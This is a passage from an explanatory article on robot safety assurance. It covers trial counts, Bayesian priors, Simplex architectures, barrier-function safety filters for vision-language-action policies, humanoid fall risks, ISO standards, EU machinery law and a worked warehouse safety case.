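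Testing in many places covers more of the conditions a robot will meet. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. Each comparison ran two policies on the same task in the same setting. When the researchers chose the most informative pairs of policies, they needed 400 to 500 comparisons to produce a ranking that agreed about 90% with the final one, rather than the roughly 1,000 needed when they chose pairs evenly.

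These rankings were a poor guide to how the policies ranked after extra training on particular tasks. After that training, the rankings differed widely between types of robot, with an agreement of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking also doesn't show how good the best policy is. On the humanoid robot, no policy completed any of five tasks, even after training on 100 demonstrations of each, although some policies got further than others.

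### Can a proof reduce the number of trials?

The calculations so far leave out what an engineer knows before the first trial. Bayesian statistics lets her include this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which she updates after each result. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, 298 failure-free trials are needed to make it 95% probable that the failure rate is below 1%, almost the same number as before.

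Suppose instead that the engineer has a proof that the robot never fails, but isn't sure that the proof's model matches the real robot. If it doesn't match, she treats every failure rate as equally likely. The number of failure-free trials she needs then depends on how much she trusts the proof:

| Probability that the proof applies to the real robot | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 298 |
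| 10% | 75 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 90% | 2 |

The obvious objection is that with a 90% prior, two trials add almost nothing, so the conclusion depends on a number the engineer chose. She may also work for the company that sells the robot. To justify 90%, she would need a record of how often similar proofs have held up on similar robots. Her alternative to the proof may also be too simple. A mismatch such as a delayed sensor or unusual glare might make the robot fail once in 500 attempts, and a few successful trials can hardly distinguish such a robot from one that never fails. Publishing the whole table would at least let a sceptical reader choose a different row.

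A proof that covers only part of the robot's work can also reduce the number of trials needed, without requiring a prior. Suppose a proof rules out failure in ordinary light, and glare affects at most one attempt in ten. To show that the overall failure rate is below 1%, the engineer only has to show that the robot fails in less than 10% of attempts in glare. That takes 29 failure-free trials in glare, compared with 299 in mixed conditions without the proof.

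This still depends on the proof applying to the real robot and on the engineer knowing how common glare is. In the sunnier kitchen, where glare affects three attempts in ten, the same 29 trials would show only that the robot fails in less than about 3% of attempts.

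## Can a separate safety system make up for a controller that cannot be verified?

Nobody can yet prove that a vision-language-action model (VLA) will keep a robot arm away from somebody's hand, and proving it by trials alone could take centuries of robot time. Engineers can instead add a simpler system that takes over when the VLA is about to do something dangerous, and verify only that system.

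### A simple backup for a complicated controller

The classic design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which can be a neural network, normally controls the robot but has no guarantees. A backup controller may be slow or clumsy but has to keep the robot safe. A decision module checks the robot's state and the actions the first controller proposes, and switches to the backup if those actions might lead to danger.

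For the mug robot, the backup could be to brake every joint. Before each action, the decision module calculates where the arm would be afterwards and whether braking from there would stop it short of the zone where people put their hands. The action goes ahead only if it would. Otherwise the arm brakes at once, which still stops it in time because the module confirmed this before allowing the previous action. An arm that starts in a state from which it can brake safely therefore never enters the zone, whatever the policy outputs, and developers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof.

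The unverified controller can even be a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

The switching logic is the hardest part to design, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). The mug robot will keep freezing when nobody is in danger if the module switches too early, and braking won't help if it switches too late.

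Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional version, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. That would be no use for a robot that has to keep working after somebody walks past. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action. They applied it to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas.

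The backup doesn't have to be verified in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. The guarantee then depends on the checks being correct and finishing before the next command.

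### How much room does a robot need to stop?

Suppose a wheeled robot is moving at speed *v*, its brakes slow it by *a*, and it takes a time *t* to react. The distance it needs to stop is

distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.15 m before the brakes act and 0.375 m while braking. It must therefore keep 0.525 m clear in front of it.

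At 3 m/s the stopping distance is 1.8 m, more than three times as far. If a heavy load halves the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.9 m to stop even at the original speed. With the original speed and braking, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in the 0.6 seconds it takes to stop, so the clear distance has to be about 1.49 m.

A monitor that uses this rule lets the policy do what it likes until the last moment and then brakes hard. A safety filter can intervene more gently by changing the policy's command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a barrier function *h*, the same tool that engineers use to prove a controller safe in advance. The condition is

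rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number. For a stationary obstacle, let *h* be the gap minus 0.525 m. The robot may then approach at no more than *αh*. If *α* is 2 per second, it can travel at 1.5 m/s until the gap is 1.275 m. It has to slow to 0.5 m/s by the time the gap is 0.775 m, and it never gets closer than 0.525 m.

Of the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's. For example, when the gap is 0.775 m, the policy might command 1 m/s towards a shelf and 0.8 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the shelf to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

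The value of *α* has to suit the brakes. With *α* = 2, the robot never needs to brake at more than 3 m/s², which is its limit. With *α* = 4, it could keep going at full speed until the gap was 0.9 m, but would then need to brake at 6 m/s². Because the robot can't brake that hard, the formula would no longer guarantee safety.

### Filters around learned policies

An arm needs many such conditions, because its elbow can hit something while its hand is clear. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a filter that protects the whole arm while π0.5 controls it. Depth sensors produce a three-dimensional map of the obstacles, from which a program calculates an *h* that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between them. The filter then applies this condition to hundreds of points on the arm:

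∇*h* · *ẏ* + ∂*h*/∂*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *ẏ* is the velocity of the point. The first term is the effect of the arm's movement on *h*, and the second is the effect of the obstacles' movement. The program pads the obstacles slightly so that the parts of the arm between the points are safe too. When the robot picks something up, the filter adds points around that object.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles, using 1,600 simulated rollouts for each method. They compared it with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the hand:

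| | No filter | Hand only (VLSA) | Whole arm and held object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

The new filter allowed about a third as many collisions as VLSA, but the robot didn't complete more tasks safely. It often failed because the policy kept commanding actions that the filter blocked. VLSA also had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave it the identity of the obstacle. Protecting the held object made a large difference. Without that protection, the robot avoided collisions in only 76.7% of rollouts.

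The filter comes with a proof, but 8.8% of rollouts ended in a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions to obstacles the sensors never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's simplified shapes, which sometimes disturbed the arm's movement. The first two problems would also affect a real robot.

They also ran the filter on a real Franka arm that had learned to put a banana in a bowl from 430 demonstrations without obstacles. In one continuous run, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm completed the task twice while *h* stayed positive. This shows that the system runs fast enough on real hardware, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

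A filter that pushes the arm aside can also make the policy fail, because the arm ends up in positions that its training demonstrations didn't cover. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter, PACS, that avoids this by only slowing the robot along its planned path. PACS turns each action chunk into a smooth path. At every safety step, it calculates everywhere the robot and a nearby person could be while the robot continues briefly and then stops. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot continues. If they do, it carries out the most recent stopping motion that passed this check. For tasks that involve touching people, the filter allows an overlap if the robot's energy is too low to hurt anyone.

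The policy's inputs include camera images and joint angles but no speeds. A slowed robot therefore doesn't look unfamiliar to the policy.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real Franka arm in three tasks: sorting blocks next to a person's hand, taking a block from a hand, and putting a fork in a mouth. They ran 30 rollouts per setting and used a printed face with a cut-out mouth for the measured feeding trials.

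| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in an unsafe state without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Without the filter, every rollout broke the safety rules, and the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average. With PACS, the robot was never in an unsafe state. On the sorting task, the success rate was 80% with PACS and 43% with a barrier-function filter.

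The contrast between 56% and zero is less dramatic than it sounds, because "unsafe" here means that a harmful collision was possible given how fast the person might move, not that one happened. PACS also enforces the same rule that the researchers used to score it, so the zero mainly shows that the software worked. More surprisingly, the robot completed almost as many tasks with PACS as without it. With no violations in 120 filtered rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 2.5%, so most of the case for safety has to rest on the calculation and its assumptions.

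PACS is also meant only for obstacles that move away. If somebody puts a box in the robot's path, the robot can only stop and wait. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

### What the filter doesn't know

Every guarantee in these experiments depends on knowing where things are. If the wheeled robot's sensor overestimates the gap by 0.2 m, the robot starts braking when the obstacle is really 0.325 m away, and hits it at about 1.1 m/s. If the sensor misses a glass door, the robot hits the door at full speed.

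PACS allows for measurement errors, sensor delay and human movement, but only up to limits that engineers choose. Wilkinson and colleagues update their map 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 5 cm between updates. Their software also discards any reading within a few centimetres of where the arm should be, so that the robot doesn't treat its own arm as an obstacle. A finger already that close when the robot starts could therefore be missing from the map.

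If the filter relies on a neural network to recognise people, the safety system has the same verification problem as the controller, and a mistake there is worse. A simple laser scanner that reacts to anything solid has an advantage because it doesn't need to recognise people.

Even good sensing won't help with hazards that don't depend on distance. Suppose somebody tells the robot to put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. The arm can carry out the instruction without touching anything it shouldn't, and the bowl will melt. Wilkinson's filter probably wouldn't prevent this, because the software removes the pick-up and placement targets from the obstacle map, as it must for the robot to touch them.

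Some researchers try to add rules that depend on what the objects in a scene are. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a language model to infer rules from the scene, such as not moving a cup of water over a laptop, and a barrier-function filter to enforce them. The mathematics covers only the enforcement. If the language model overlooks a hot stove, or fails to recognize that it is on, the filter has no rule about it to enforce.

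Another approach is to learn which situations lead to an accident. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) builds a filter on a learned representation of the scene, so it can handle hazards such as spilling. The filter rarely intervened unnecessarily when paired with a competent policy, and the only violation was one spilled Skittle. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea to written constraints such as "avoid the [object]" and tests it in simulation. These filters cover more hazards than a distance rule, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that they are only as good as the learned models they use.

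### Robots with no safe "off"

When an engineer cuts the power to most industrial arms, brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays where it is. Safety engineers call this a safe state, and both Simplex and PACS rely on the robot being able to reach one. A standing humanoid has no such state. If an 80 kg humanoid's centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor, a fall releases about 700 joules. Not all of that energy would reach a person underneath, but it is more than 2,600 times the limit Römer and colleagues used for a free collision with a hand.

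A humanoid's backup therefore has to balance, walk or sit down, which takes working motors, sensors and software. It may also need a neural network, so it can be almost as hard to verify as the controller it replaces. This removes much of the advantage of Simplex, which is that the backup is simple.

Manufacturers say they are solving this. Agility Robotics claims that its Digit 5 humanoid continuously looks for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The founder of Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Mint, that if a knee joint stops responding, the company's 80 kg 4NE1 will try to regain its balance and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself like an imploding building.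 Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting its robot's arms on a heavy wheeled base.

Nvidia is building a safety framework called Halos. According to Business Report's summary of a Bloomberg article, it combines the robot's own computer, outside sensors and monitoring software, so that one system can override another whose assessment of the situation is wrong. Amit Goel, an Nvidia director, said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. This could prevent unnecessary stops, but it could also make the two less independent. If both rely on the same wrong estimate of where a person is, the safety brain adds little protection.

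These are all the makers' own claims. A buyer would need to know how often the robot fails to detect a person, how long it takes to kneel, and whether it can still kneel if a knee joint is broken.

### What the standards certify

Safety standards for machines mostly concern safety functions, which are things a machine does specifically to prevent injury, such as stopping when somebody opens a gate. ISO 13849 grades the control systems that carry out these functions from level a to e. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour, and at level e below one in ten million.

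Engineers calculate this failure rate because measuring it would take centuries of operation. The calculation uses how often the components fail, whether there is a second channel in case the first fails, and how many faults the system can detect by itself. This works because the failure rates of switches and relays are well known. No comparable rates are known for a policy with billions of parameters, which can choose the wrong action even when every component is working correctly.

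The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits and specifies how reliable they must be. These functions have to work whatever the main controller does, so a manufacturer can meet the requirements without showing that the robot picks up the right mug. A certificate for the emergency stop therefore provides no evidence about the robot's learned controller.

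No current standard deals properly with balancing robots in industry. According to the proposal for a new one, published by the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. ISO lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft. Carole Franklin, a standards director at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028.

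The draft covers only workplaces that the public can't freely enter, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It therefore wouldn't apply to a dancing humanoid in a restaurant or a remote-controlled one at an amusement park. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), also found that standards lag behind the technology.

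### What European law asks for

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It requires an outside assessment for six categories of machinery, according to a European Parliament summary. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Nemko Digital, a certification company, lists machines with such systems built in as a related category.

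Both categories depend on the AI performing a safety function. A network that detects people and stops the robot could qualify, although it's unclear whether a network counts as self-evolving after its training ends. A policy that only moves mugs, with a conventional safety system around it, seems to fall outside both.

The AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI, but since July 2026 most of them no longer apply directly to machinery. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

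Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* disagrees, arguing that the change leaves the rules for AI safety components unsettled for two years. It gives the example of a forklift whose emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but Social Europe objects that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

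Machinery is in regulatory limbo, but its move to the other list isn't the main cause. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even without the move. It matters more whether the Commission's new requirements turn out to be as strict as the ones they replace.

The Omnibus's definition of a safety component could bring learned policies into the law's scope, because it includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, even if the component isn't meant to protect them. A policy that moves a heavy robot arm near people might qualify. However, the AI Act's original test for high-risk AI in products also required that the product need an outside assessment, and many robots don't need one.

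### A safety case for a warehouse robot

A buyer therefore has certificates for some parts of a robot, trial results for others, and perhaps a proof. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one overall claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a particular kind of evidence.

Imagine a wheeled robot with an arm that moves boxes between low shelves in a warehouse. A VLA controls it, its top speed is 1.5 m/s, and staff walk past it all day. The overall claim is that the robot won't seriously injure anyone in this warehouse. A safety case might look like this:

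| Claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot detects a person 1.6 m away, it stops before reaching them | Proof from the stopping-distance rule | A person running, or anything else outside the model |
| The real brakes and delay match the numbers in the proof | Measurements with the heaviest load on the most slippery floor | Worn brakes, spilled oil |
| The scanner and brakes work when needed | Certified failure rate, such as level d | Poor maintenance |
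| The scanner detects people in every posture | Tests with dark clothing, thin legs and people lying down | A posture or material nobody tested |
| The arm can't press hard enough to injure anyone | Limits on force and speed outside the policy, checked with a force sensor | A sharp object in the gripper |
| The robot doesn't drop boxes on people | Real trials of the policy, plus a weight limit and low shelves | New kinds of boxes, a retrained policy |
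| The conditions stay as described | Inspections, incident records and rules about updates | Nobody reads the records |

The first five claims hold even if the policy fails at half its tasks. Only the claim about dropping boxes depends on how well the policy works, and the owner can make that claim easier to support by keeping the boxes light and the shelves low. A learned failure alarm might help too, but a case that relied on it would also need evidence of how many failures it misses.

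Writing the claims down helps show which one is weakest. Suppose somebody steps in front of the robot ten times an hour and the scanner misses one person in 100,000. It would then miss somebody about once every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as level d allows the stopping system to fail, and improving the brakes would barely help. To show by counting alone that misses happen less than once in a million hours, the owner would need about 30 million encounters without a miss. The owner therefore has to justify the scanner mainly by how it works, with tests of the people and clothing it is most likely to miss.

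A safety case can still be wrong, and the company that writes it often wants to sell the robot. A reviewer might accept a plausible argument too readily, as people did with the specifications in Siu's experiment. It helps to have someone independent look for a situation in which every listed claim is true but a person still gets hurt. In this warehouse, for example, the robot might place a box where it blocks a fire exit.

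The case also applies only to this robot and this use. If the owner replaced the wheels with legs, the stopping-distance proof would no longer be enough, because the robot could stop before hitting a person and then fall on them.
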